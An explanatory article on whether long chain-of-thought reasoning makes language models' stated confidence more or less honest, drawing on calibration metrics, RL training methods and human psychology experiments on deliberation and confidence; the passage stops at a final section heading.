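# How extended deliberation changes the honesty of a language model's stated uncertainty

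## Stated confidence, calibration and two kinds of honesty

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When asked how sure it is of an answer, it can reply with a number ("90%") or a phrase ("almost certain"). This reply is the model's stated confidence, which research papers usually call verbalized confidence. People want it because it helps them decide which answers to act on and which to check.

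Many of the most capable language models now write at length before they answer, trying an approach, checking it, and sometimes starting over. This might improve the honesty of their stated confidence, since two attempts with different results are good reason for doubt. It might also reduce it, since a long argument for an answer can make the answer look better than it is. Researchers have reported both effects. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they measured different things, and "honest" can mean two quite different things when applied to a language model.

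### Chains of thought and the training behind them

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes while working towards an answer. Users can get a short one from almost any model by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) point to a difference besides length, which they call slow thinking, in which the model explores alternatives, verifies results and backtracks.

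*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes in detail how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained such a model. The first version, R1-Zero, started from a model that had learned only to predict text. DeepSeek then trained it using only reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote answers, a program scored them, and each update made high-scoring outputs more likely. For mathematics, the program compared the final answer with the known one, and for code it ran tests. Output in the required format earned a further reward, but nothing scored the reasoning itself. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Responses also grew steadily longer during training, although no part of the reward depended on length.

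*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the common name for this kind of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A plainer name is "correctness-only reinforcement learning". It replaces the reward model, a separate network that predicts human ratings, with a function that checks answers. In its pure form, as Damani, Puri and colleagues write it in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0. A lucky guess therefore scores as much as a sound derivation, and "I don't know" scores the same as an error, so a model that is unsure never lowers its score by guessing instead of saying so.

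DeepSeek turned these rewards into updates with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, 16 in DeepSeek's runs, and the algorithm gives answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training then raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others, within limits on how far one step may go. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the intuition as comparing several answers to one question. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and only correctness counts, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes nothing to training. The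 formula doesn't include stated confidence, so two right answers have the same advantage even if one is followed by "55% sure" and the other by "99% sure".

### Three ways to read a model's confidence

Asking a model to state its confidence takes the least computation, since it adds only a few tokens to the output. It also works on any model, including those that a company offers only through a paid interface. Yoon and colleagues had their models choose one of ten bins, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". However, a model generates this number like any other text, and nothing in that process ties it to the quality of the answer. Instruction-tuned models with three to nine billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time whether or not they are right, according to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026). In *Same Answer,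 Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave five open models ready-made answers and had them write only the probability. The stated probability changed with how a correct answer was written, and it hardly separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

A researcher can instead look at the probabilities behind the words. At every step a model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the probabilities of the tokens that make up the answer give a score, the answer-token probability. Kim and Kang take their geometric mean, so that long answers do not lose out merely for being long:

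$$c_{\text{tok}} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)^{1/T}$$

An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.4} = 0.6$. The calculation takes little compute, but it needs token probabilities, which companies often withhold. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the GPT-5 series' error message, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." Another user got the probabilities from GPT-5.1 with reasoning effort set to "none", which removes the deliberation. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) compares a small claim-checking model with the frontier model Astra, but reports calibration only for the small model because Astra provided no probability to assess.

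Even when token probabilities are available, their meaning is not obvious. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that they measure how likely the tokens are, not whether the answer is correct. If a model splits its probability between two spellings of the same name, both spellings score low even though the model may be certain of the name. The score also depends heavily on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and changed only that text. The average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, and the ranking of the answers also changed.

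Damani and colleagues found that their models usually settle on an answer within the chain of thought. When the model then writes its final answer, it is more or less copying, and this alone makes the probability of that answer high.

The remaining method is to run the model $K$ times on the same question and score its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common answer. This needs no access to the model's internals, but each extra run of a reasoning model means another full chain of thought. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, allowed up to 60,000 tokens per run. The score is also coarse, since with two runs it can only be 0.5 or 1.

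In their results from three open reasoning models, a single stated confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 71% of the time on mathematics. Agreement between two runs did equally well but took twice the compute, and agreement among eight runs reached 79%. Averaging stated confidence and agreement over just two runs gave 84%, which suggests that the two measures carry partly different information. Agreement measures only how stable an answer is, and a model can give the same wrong answer very consistently.

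### Scoring confidence against outcomes

Suppose a model has answered $N$ questions. Write $q_i$ for its confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ for the outcome, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with frequency: of the answers to which it gives 70%, 70% are right. The usual measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, often ten, and takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, weighted by the number of answers in it:

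$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score skips the bins and takes the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i - y_i)^2$$

It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Some researchers therefore now build it into the training reward.

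Discrimination is a different property from calibration. It is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. The standard measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(q_{\text{right}} > q_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(q_{\text{right}} = q_{\text{wrong}})$$

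A value of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about which answers are right.

Now take three models that each answer ten questions and get six right.

| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 every time | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.6 every time | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.8 on six answers (five right), 0.3 on four (one right) | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.79 |

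Model A is overconfident by 0.3 on average, which is its ECE. Model C's ECE is the weighted average of the gaps in its two bins. In the upper bin, accuracy is 5/6 and confidence is 0.8, a gap of 0.033. In the lower bin, accuracy is 1/4 and confidence is 0.3, a gap of 0.05. The upper bin holds six of the ten answers and the lower bin four, so the ECE is 0.04. Model C's AUROC compares each of its 6 right answers with each of its 4 wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 15 pairs, equal confidence in 8 and lower confidence in 1. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (15 + 4)/24 = 0.79.

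Model B has a perfect ECE, but it reports 0.6 for every answer, so its confidence doesn't help a reader find the four wrong answers out of ten. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make the same point with the same constant 0.6 in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. Model C's confidence is informative because it is both calibrated and discriminating, so a reader can act on it. Someone who has time to check only four of its answers can pick the four at 0.3 and will catch three of the four errors.

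The Brier score depends on both properties. If a model gives the same confidence $q$ to every answer and is right with frequency $p$, its score is $p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$. With six right out of ten, the first term is 0.24, which is the lowest score a constant confidence can achieve. Model B scores exactly 0.24, and model A scores 0.09 higher because it is overconfident. Model C scores 0.16 only because its confidence varies with the outcome.

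Real systems can closely resemble model A. Damani and colleagues trained a model with correctness-only rewards on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. It got 63% right, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 and an ECE and Brier score of 0.37 each. Writing "100%" after every answer would give the same figures. The model's answer-token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72 and an ECE of 0.36, so they ranked correct answers above incorrect ones fairly well but were far too high overall.

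That combination is easy to reproduce. If model C had written 0.99 and 0.98 instead of 0.8 and 0.3, its AUROC would still be 0.79, but its ECE would be 0.39 and an ordinary reader would not notice the difference between the two numbers. Yoon and colleagues found something similar in models without reasoning training. On multiple-choice tests, these models tended to give 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it was not and they had to pick the nearest one. These two confidence levels, based on a hint from the test format, were enough to raise the AUROC.

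How much discrimination a model needs depends on its use. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and must withhold its least certain answers until only 5% of those remaining are wrong. At an AUROC of 0.71, it has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At 0.85 it still loses about 28%, and the loss drops below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. Published values for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85, so Model C is about as good as such systems get, but it is still far from separating correct answers from wrong ones.

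### Matching the world and matching the model

All these scores compare a report with the world. An honest report could also mean one that matches what the speaker believes, and in ordinary life this may be the more natural meaning. A witness who sincerely misremembers, for example, is wrong but not lying. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) measure this kind of honesty in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* They call a response faithful when the certainty of its wording matches the model's internal confidence, whether or not that confidence is well founded.

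Their definition needs two quantities for each claim $A$ in a response. The decisiveness, $\text{dec}(A)$, is the probability that a reader would give the claim on the strength of the wording alone. "I think" lowers it, and for "80% sure" it should be about 0.8. The internal confidence, $\text{conf}(A)$, comes from repeated sampling: ask the question again 20 times and take the share of new answers that do not contradict the claim. For a response with $n$ claims,

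$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{A}\bigl|\text{dec}(A) - \text{conf}(A)\bigr|$$

The truth of the claims plays no part in this. Needless hedging and unearned certainty lower the score alike.

A report can pass this test and still be badly calibrated. The 2024 paper gives the example of a model that learned from conspiracy forums and absorbed some of their falsehoods. If the model repeats one of these falsehoods all 20 times it is asked, and also writes "98% sure", its faithfulness is 0.98 even though its answer is false. A model with many such beliefs would be badly calibrated but would still report its own state accurately. Yona and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, call these errors "honest mistakes" and see no remedy except giving the model better knowledge. To look calibrated on such claims, the model would have to write something like "I think A, but I'm really not sure", which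 would express doubt that is absent from its internal state.

Model B shows the reverse. Suppose every new sample agrees with its answer on five of its ten questions, and only one sample in five agrees on the other five. Its internal confidence is then 1.0 on the first five questions and 0.2 on the rest. It states a confidence of 0.6 on all ten, which is perfectly calibrated but differs from its internal confidence by 0.4 every time. Its faithfulness is 0.6.

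A score of 0.6 seems high for a model whose stated confidence never varies, so Yona and colleagues compare models by averaging faithfulness evenly over all levels of internal confidence. A model that always sounds certain then gets 0.5. This only partly corrects the problem, because a model that wrote "50%" after everything would get 0.75. A middling score can therefore come from uniform hedging as well as from real self-report.

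The two kinds of honesty coincide when a model's internal confidence is calibrated, that is, when the answers it repeats 80% of the time are right 80% of the time. When they conflict, the 2026 paper argues for pursuing faithfulness, because a model may lack the information to separate its truths from its errors, whereas its own uncertainty is by definition somewhere inside it. That is plausible, but the model may not be able to access that uncertainty. The share of 20 fresh samples that agree is measured across 20 runs, and the model has to write its report during one. Whether it can estimate that share is an empirical question, and Yona and colleagues themselves warn that a model could learn the style of hedging without detecting its own uncertainty.

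Reasoning models complicate a definition built on short factual answers, because their internal uncertainty can be measured before or after deliberation. Suppose a chain of thought settles on 1961. If we sample 20 continuations from that point, all 20 may give 1961, but if we start 20 new chains from the bare question, perhaps 11 will. A stated confidence of 95% is faithful to the model's uncertainty after deliberation but far from its uncertainty before. Anyone who claims that deliberation makes a model's reports more or less faithful has to specify which of the two they mean.

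### Deliberation and training as separate causes

Unlike an ordinary model, a reasoning model writes a long chain of thought when it answers and has been through the training that produces them. Both the chain of thought and the training could change the model's stated confidence, and their effects could be opposite. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary model from the same family can't separate these effects, because the two models differ in both respects.

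One of the models Yoon and colleagues included, Alibaba's Qwen3, allows a cleaner test because users can turn its thinking mode on and off. The weights are the same in both modes, so any difference between the modes must come from what the model writes before it answers. But Qwen3 had already been trained for long reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show what effect that training had.

One can measure the effect of training by comparing a model before and after it, as Damani and colleagues did with a single base model. But reinforcement learning can itself lengthen the chains of thought, as it did for DeepSeek, and then the comparison again mixes the effect of training with the effect of length unless the experimenter holds length fixed.

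Higher accuracy can also improve a model's calibration score without any change in its stated confidence. Suppose model A thinks longer and gets eight of ten answers right instead of six, but still writes 0.9 every time. Its ECE falls from 0.30 to 0.10, while its AUROC stays at 0.5. For this reason, Yoon and colleagues included trivia-style questions, on which a chain of thought adds little accuracy, so that a better score there would more likely reflect better confidence reports.

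## How explaining and deliberating change human confidence and preferences

Psychologists were testing how deliberation affects people long before language models existed. In a typical experiment, some participants explain something or list reasons while others answer straight away or do an unrelated task, and the experimenters compare their confidence or preferences. None of the participants has had special training in long reasoning, so these experiments test deliberation on its own. The results are mixed, as they are with models. The experimenters controlled what people thought about as well as how long they thought, which helps explain why the results differ.

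### Explaining one possibility

In 1977, Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz gave participants the case histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to explain why a patient might later have done a particular thing, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps, an American volunteer program. Although these participants knew the event was hypothetical, they later judged it to be more likely than other participants did.

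Merely imagining an event may make people think it more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine the outcome of the 1976 US presidential election before it took place. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning then thought a Carter victory more likely than did those who imagined Gerald Ford winning. Carroll's explanation was that people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can imagine it, and that imagining the outcome had made it easier to imagine again.

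In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), Derek Koehler reviewed such experiments and proposed a different cause. To explain a hypothesis, people temporarily assume that it is true and ask how well it accounts for the evidence. This leads them to frame the problem in terms of the hypothesis, read ambiguous evidence in its favor and search for more evidence that supports it. They don't do the same for the alternatives, which therefore seem less likely even if nobody has found anything wrong with them. On this account, any task that requires treating a hypothesis as true should raise confidence in it, even if the task involves no explanation.

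People can also push their own attitudes in one direction without any such instruction. In 1978, Abraham Tesser reviewed experiments in which participants met a likable or an unlikable partner and then either thought about the partner or did something distracting. Those who thought about the partner formed more extreme opinions, liking the likable one more and the unlikable one less. Tesser argued that people use their beliefs about which traits go together to add details that fit their first impression and reinterpret those that don't. These experiments show that thought can strengthen an opinion without new information. They don't show that people become more confident or less accurate, because an extreme attitude isn't necessarily a confident one and there is no correct answer to how likable somebody is.

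Stuart Oskamp's 1965 experiment used questions that had correct answers. According to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, participants read a case study in four parts and reported their confidence as they went. Confidence and accuracy were fairly close at first, but confidence rose with each part while accuracy did not improve significantly. By the end, more than 90% of participants were overconfident. They were reading more as well as thinking more, so either or both could have raised their confidence. Still, the experiment shows that people can become more confident as they accumulate material for a case, even if the material doesn't help them answer.

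### Listing reasons against one's own answer

If overconfidence comes from attending mostly to one side, it should shrink when people have to consider the other. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) tested this with general-knowledge questions that had two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. Participants chose an answer and gave a probability between 0.5 and 1 that it was right. They answered ten questions this way. For the next ten, they first had to write down every reason they could find for and against both answers and rate the strength of each reason. The results come from 68 people.

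| | Ordinary instructions | Reasons listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion right | 0.629 | 0.669 |
| Average confidence | 0.720 | 0.697 |
| Overconfidence | 0.091 | 0.028 |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.209 |

When participants listed reasons, their overconfidence fell by more than two thirds, without any feedback on earlier answers. Koriat and colleagues wrote that the calibration was among the best they had ever observed. But lower confidence accounts for only 0.023 of the 0.063 reduction. The other 0.040 came from participants getting more answers right, an increase that was not statistically significant on its own. Part of the effect of listing reasons may therefore come from better answers rather than better judgments of confidence.

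Koriat and colleagues split the Brier score into terms for accuracy, calibration and resolution. Resolution measures how much accuracy varies with stated confidence, so it is related to discrimination. About 0.017 of the improvement came from calibration, 0.012 from accuracy and 0.009 from resolution. Only the change in calibration was statistically significant. Resolution doubled, from 0.009 to 0.018, but with so few answers per person this could easily be chance.

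A second experiment, with 200 new participants, compared the effects of supporting and contradicting reasons. After choosing an answer, one group wrote a reason supporting it, another wrote a reason contradicting it, and a third wrote one of each. They then stated their confidence. Writing a supporting reason had almost no effect on overconfidence, which was 0.098 under ordinary instructions and 0.094 after writing the reason. Koriat and colleagues inferred that people already think of supporting reasons when asked how sure they are. In the group that wrote a contradicting reason, overconfidence fell from 0.074 to 0.052, and the calibration term of the Brier score fell from 0.015 to 0.009. The drop in the calibration term just reached significance.

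The results for the group that wrote both kinds of reason are harder to interpret. Its calibration did not improve significantly, which surprised the researchers. They suggested that even one supporting reason might be enough to restore the usual bias, and noted that the objections people wrote in this group often only qualified the supporting reason. Yet the group's calibration term fell from 0.012 to 0.006, the same drop as in the group that wrote only objections, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference between the two groups. However, when another 44 people wrote a reason for each answer before choosing, their calibration didn't improve either.

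In Koriat and colleagues' first experiment, people were more confident when they had written a stronger reason for their chosen answer, but no less confident when they had written a stronger objection to it. The probability they stated had a correlation of 0.66 with the strength of their first reason for the chosen answer, 0.00 with the strength of their first reason for the rejected answer, and −0.02 with the strength of their first reason against the chosen answer. It seems that searching for objections made people more cautious in general, but that they didn't use the objections to decide which answers to doubt.

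This fits a criticism in *Categorical Confidence*, by Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein, two of whom had worked on the earlier experiments. They pointed out that the few procedures known to reduce overconfidence may have worked by suggesting to people how to change their numbers, without giving them a better sense of what they knew. People could easily take a request for an objection as such a hint. If everyone responded by lowering every probability by the same amount, calibration could improve a great deal with no change in discrimination. The doubled resolution in the first experiment is the best evidence, though weak, that the request did more than prompt people to lower their numbers.

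### How hard the reasons are to find

Many participants found it difficult to argue against themselves. Koriat and colleagues dropped 11 of the 66 people in the contradicting group for writing only or mostly supporting reasons. People may also take the difficulty of finding objections as evidence that there aren't many.

In 2002, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker tested this idea on hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as having been predictable once you know it. Participants learned how a historical conflict had ended, then had to list either two or ten ways it might have ended differently. Those who had to list ten saw the actual outcome as more inevitable than those who had to list two, even though ten alternatives are stronger evidence against inevitability. The researchers concluded that people considered both the alternatives themselves and how hard they were to find, and that with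 ten, the difficulty had more influence.

Hindsight about a war differs from confidence in one's own answer, but the result may help explain why Koriat's first experiment worked so well. Participants had to write down all the reasons they could find, with no minimum number. They averaged 3.17 reasons per question, spread over four categories, so they presumably stopped when the search became difficult. Asking them for ten objections to each answer might have had a very different effect.

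Difficulty can also lower confidence when people struggle to support their own claim. In the same year, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets. After writing step-by-step accounts of how some of the devices worked, participants rated their understanding lower than before. The drop was much smaller, or absent, when the researchers asked about facts, procedures or the plots of films.

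Explaining something seems to lower people's confidence when they can fail to explain it and notice that they have failed. To explain a zipper, someone has to say what pulls the teeth together, and a person who doesn't know will notice the gap. Ross and colleagues found that explaining something makes it more believable, but their participants could always produce a story, because almost any life history contains something that could lead to the Peace Corps.

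### Reasons that are easy to put into words

In all these experiments people could name the considerations that mattered, but for many preferences they can't, and asking for reasons can then change the preference. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students taste and rate strawberry jams, and compared their ratings with those of experts. Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, and their ratings agreed less with the experts' than the other students' ratings did.

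In a second study, 243 students chose which courses to take, a decision they cared about more than the one in the first study. Some analyzed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion (here, the evaluations students had given the courses) than a control group's choices did. Wilson and Schooler proposed that analyzing reasons drew students' attention to the wrong criteria, while evaluating every attribute made their judgments more moderate, so that they distinguished less between the courses.

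People who disagree with experts about jam may not be wrong. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) avoided this problem in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* by measuring whether people were happy with their own choices. They showed 43 female students five posters: one by Monet, one by Van Gogh and three humorous ones, mostly of cats. Half the students wrote about why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Everyone then rated the posters and took one home.

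In the control group, 20 of 21 students chose one of the two paintings, compared with only 14 of 22 among those who had analyzed their reasons. The researchers reached 40 of the students by telephone about 25 days later, and those who had analyzed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters. The measure of satisfaction combined students' stated liking and asking price with whether they had kept the poster, hung it up and planned to take it home for the summer. The groups differed by about half a standard deviation of these measures.

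Wilson and colleagues explain this by the kinds of reasons that come to mind. People often weigh the features of a picture in a way that suits them but can't say what the weights are. Asked for reasons, they mention features that are easy to put into words and sound plausible. Someone who loves a Monet might find it easiest to say that a haystack is a boring subject. People then adopt the attitude their reasons imply. The students gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, although hardly anyone in the control group wanted one. The attitude implied by a student's reasons correlated at 0.93 with her later ratings. Weeks later, when the reasons had faded, the students returned to their old way of looking at pictures.

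This explanation implies that the students who switched to a humorous poster should be the least satisfied. They were, but this is weak evidence because the researchers reached only six of them, and these students had chosen the humorous poster rather than being assigned it. The effect on initial ratings also seemed to depend on experience. Students with little training in art rated the paintings 5.6 on a nine-point scale after analyzing their reasons, compared with 7.4 in the control group, while those with more training showed no such drop. Wilson and colleagues expect little effect for an object like a can opener, because there are few plausible reasons for liking one and most of them are the real reasons.

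In several of their earlier studies, people who analyzed their reasons were as confident in their preferences as people who had not, even though the analysis had changed those preferences. In the poster study, students' ratings predicted their choices equally well whether or not they had analyzed their reasons. The students reported their attitudes accurately at the time, but those attitudes were temporary. As with a model's chain of thought, a report can accurately describe a person's state after deliberation but reveal little about their state before it or weeks later.

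More deliberation of the same kind may not help. In a study that Wilson and colleagues mention briefly, people who analyzed their reasons on four occasions changed their attitudes roughly as much as people who did so once. *The Devil Is in the Deliberation* (Nordgren and Dijksterhuis, 2009) reports, based on five experiments, that deliberation made people's preferences less consistent.

### What survived replication

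Two bodies of research added to the evidence against deliberation, and later tests of them have had different results. One concerns verbal overshadowing, in which describing something in words makes people worse at a later task that involves it. In the original 1990 work, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed participants a video of a bank robbery. Those who then described the robber's face were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a lineup than those who did an unrelated task.

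In 2014, dozens of laboratories jointly published preregistered replications of this experiment. Writing the description immediately after the video reduced correct identifications by only 4 percentage points, while writing it 20 minutes later, shortly before the lineup, reduced them by 16 points. The effect is therefore real, but it is smaller than first reported and depends heavily on timing. The summary of *When words hurt*, by Schooler and Wilson, distinguishes three explanations. Describing a face may interfere with the memory itself, shift people to a less suitable way of processing faces, or change how much evidence they require before choosing. The distinction matters for questions about confidence because only under the third explanation would people know as much as before and merely be more reluctant to choose.

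The other claim was that people make better complex decisions if they don't deliberate. In a 2004 study, Ap Dijksterhuis briefly showed participants 48 statements about four apartments and found that they chose better after a distracting task than after thinking the choice over. He concluded that the distracted participants had kept thinking unconsciously and that unconscious thought handles complex decisions better than conscious thought.

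This claim has not held up. *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious* reports several experiments in which distraction did not improve participants' decisions. Participants already did better than chance when they chose immediately after seeing the information, so there was little need to assume that they had deliberated unconsciously. In 2015, Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues ran a replication with 399 participants and also found no benefit from distraction. Their analysis of earlier studies suggested that the positive results came mostly from small samples. The evidence that certain kinds of deliberation harm decisions is therefore much stronger than the evidence that distraction improves them.

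### Thinking on after a choice

Deliberation can also make confidence more accurate. In 2010, Timothy Pleskac and Jerome Busemeyer developed a model of how people choose and then judge their confidence, and tested it by asking participants which of two lines was longer and which of two cities had more inhabitants. In the model, people gather noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one answer. They choose that answer but keep gathering evidence, and their confidence depends on the balance of evidence when they report it. When participants took longer between choosing and reporting, their confidence better distinguished right choices from wrong ones, as the model predicts.

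A simplified version shows why. Suppose the evidence moves towards the right answer at an average rate $\delta$, with random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ per unit of time, and a person chooses when it reaches a distance $\theta$ from the starting point in either direction. After further thinking for a time $\tau$, the average support for the chosen answer is

$$\theta + \delta\tau \ \text{ if the choice was right}, \qquad \theta - \delta\tau \ \text{ if it was wrong.}$$

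At the moment of choice the two are equal, so the AUROC is 0.5. Afterwards they move apart by $2\delta\tau$, while the noise grows only with the square root of time. This gives

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt{2\tau}}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\delta/\sigma$ is 0.5, the AUROC is 0.76 after one unit of time and 0.92 after four. People who chose wrongly have time to find this out.

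All of this assumes that the later evidence is fair. Suppose instead that people favor the answer they have already chosen, as Koriat's participants did, and that this adds $b$ to its support in each unit of time, whether it is right or wrong. Average support becomes $\theta + (b + \delta)\tau$ for right choices and $\theta + (b - \delta)\tau$ for wrong ones. The difference is still $2\delta\tau$, so discrimination improves as much as before. But the average level now rises the longer people think, and unless they allow for this when they turn support into a probability, they become more overconfident. If the bias is so strong that they no longer take in contrary evidence, $\delta$ shrinks and discrimination stops improving too.

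The findings that extra thought improves confidence judgments and that it inflates confidence are therefore compatible, and both can be true of the same person. The task also matters, because people judging lines can look again or consult a fresh memory of what they saw, while people explaining a hypothetical event have nothing to check their explanation against.

### Giving the same tasks to language models

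To predict how deliberation will change someone's confidence, then, we would want to know whether they look for reasons on both sides, how hard those reasons are to find, and whether words can capture what matters. The first and last questions apply easily to a chain of thought, since we can read it to see whether it considers alternatives, and we can choose tasks that are hard to describe. The second is more doubtful, because a model uses no more computation per token to write a tenth objection than to write the first. It would take an experiment to show whether anything in the model works like felt effort.

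In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chain of thought makes language models worse at tasks on which psychologists had found that verbal thinking makes people worse. They gave six such tasks to models that are now several generations old, and had them answer either directly or after a chain of thought. They predicted that models would also do worse after a chain of thought, but only where the limits that cause the human failure also apply to models. The table gives some of the results.

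| Task | Model | Direct answer | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning an artificial grammar | GPT-4o | 94.0% right | 62.5% right |
| Recognizing a face | GPT-4o | 64.0% right | 51.2% right |
| Learning labels with exceptions | GPT-4o | 2.9 rounds needed | 12.5 rounds needed |
| Spotting a contradiction | GPT-4o | 53.2% right | 93.9% right |
| Spotting a contradiction | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.2% right | 68.2% right |
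| Judging water in tilted cups | GPT-4o | 38% right | 40% right |
| Choosing the best apartment | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81% right | 95% right |

Models showed the same failure as people on the first three tasks. In the grammar task, a model saw strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to judge whether new strings followed them too. People learn such patterns better when they don't try to state them, because verbalizing pushes them to look for a definite solution, according to a conference poster by Liu and colleagues. The largest drop in accuracy in the study was 36.3 percentage points, between GPT-4o answering directly and o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Those two models also differ in their training, so the drop of about 31 points when GPT-4o itself used chain of thought is better evidence that chain of thought lowered accuracy.

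People get worse at recognizing a face when they describe its individual features, because they identify faces largely by how the features are arranged. All six models that Liu and colleagues tested did worse with a chain of thought, five of them significantly. Two of the six scored below the chance level of 20% even when answering directly, often because they said all the pictures showed the same person, so their results add little evidence.

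In the third task, models learned to sort ten vehicles into two classes over repeated rounds with feedback. One feature predicted the class 80% of the time, but each vehicle also had a unique color, so memorizing the class for each color would give a perfect score. People who explain their answers tend to look for a general rule and make mistakes on the exceptions. GPT-4o did much the same. When it answered directly, it usually had a perfect round by the second or third attempt. With a chain of thought, it stayed at about eight out of ten, even though its context still included the earlier rounds with all the right answers. The comparison with people isn't exact, because people in the original study explained the answers after getting feedback, while the models reasoned before each guess.

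The other three tasks gave mixed results, and Liu and colleagues offer a separate reason for each. When people explain how two contradictory statements could both be true, they get worse at noticing the contradiction. Most models scored close to chance on this task when they answered directly, so their accuracy had little room to fall, and a chain of thought helped several of them with the logic. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the best direct score, did slightly worse with a chain of thought. In the task with the cups, people do better when they imagine tilting them than when they reason in words. Models have no experience of moving cups to draw on, and a chain of thought did not significantly change the performance of any of the five.

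The apartment task was based on Dijksterhuis's experiment. Liu and colleagues argue that people had to rely on a general impression because they couldn't remember all the statements, while a model can reread them all and add them up. That is plausible, but a simpler possibility is that the effect doesn't exist in people, since later experiments didn't find it in them either.

How strongly the study supports a parallel between people and models therefore depends on how one counts the tasks. In the three where models fail as people do, the effects are large. The other three are less informative, because Liu and colleagues had to adapt them for models, and as they acknowledge, the changes may have removed whatever causes the failure in people. Their more modest claim, that psychology is a good place to look for tasks on which a chain of thought does harm, has stronger support. They found significantly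 more failures, and larger ones, among their 50 results than among 378 earlier comparisons of direct answers and chains of thought.

They measured the models' accuracy but did not ask how sure the models were. If a model's accuracy on faces drops by 13 percentage points and its stated confidence stays the same, its overconfidence grows by 13 points. If the chain of thought also reveals how unsure the model is, its confidence might fall just as far. The human experiments don't establish which outcome to expect, because Wilson's participants changed their minds without losing confidence, while Rozenblit and Keil's lost confidence in what they had thought they understood.

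Newer models still lose accuracy on some tasks when they think longer, though these aren't always the tasks on which people do worse when they deliberate. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense reasoning, found that extended thinking helped with questions about social intent, which require looking past the literal meaning. It hurt on some questions about everyday physics and on trick questions about the scope of a phrase, where the model sometimes replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one.

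*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested language models on questions about what other people believe or intend. The models failed more often when they deliberated longer, which could just mean that hard questions lead to long chains of thought. But limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the failures, so length was probably part of the cause. The models also often started from the answer options and worked backwards to a justification, much as Koriat suspected that people do. They chose wrong options less often when they had to reason to an answer before comparing it with the options.

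## What happens to stated confidence when a model thinks longer

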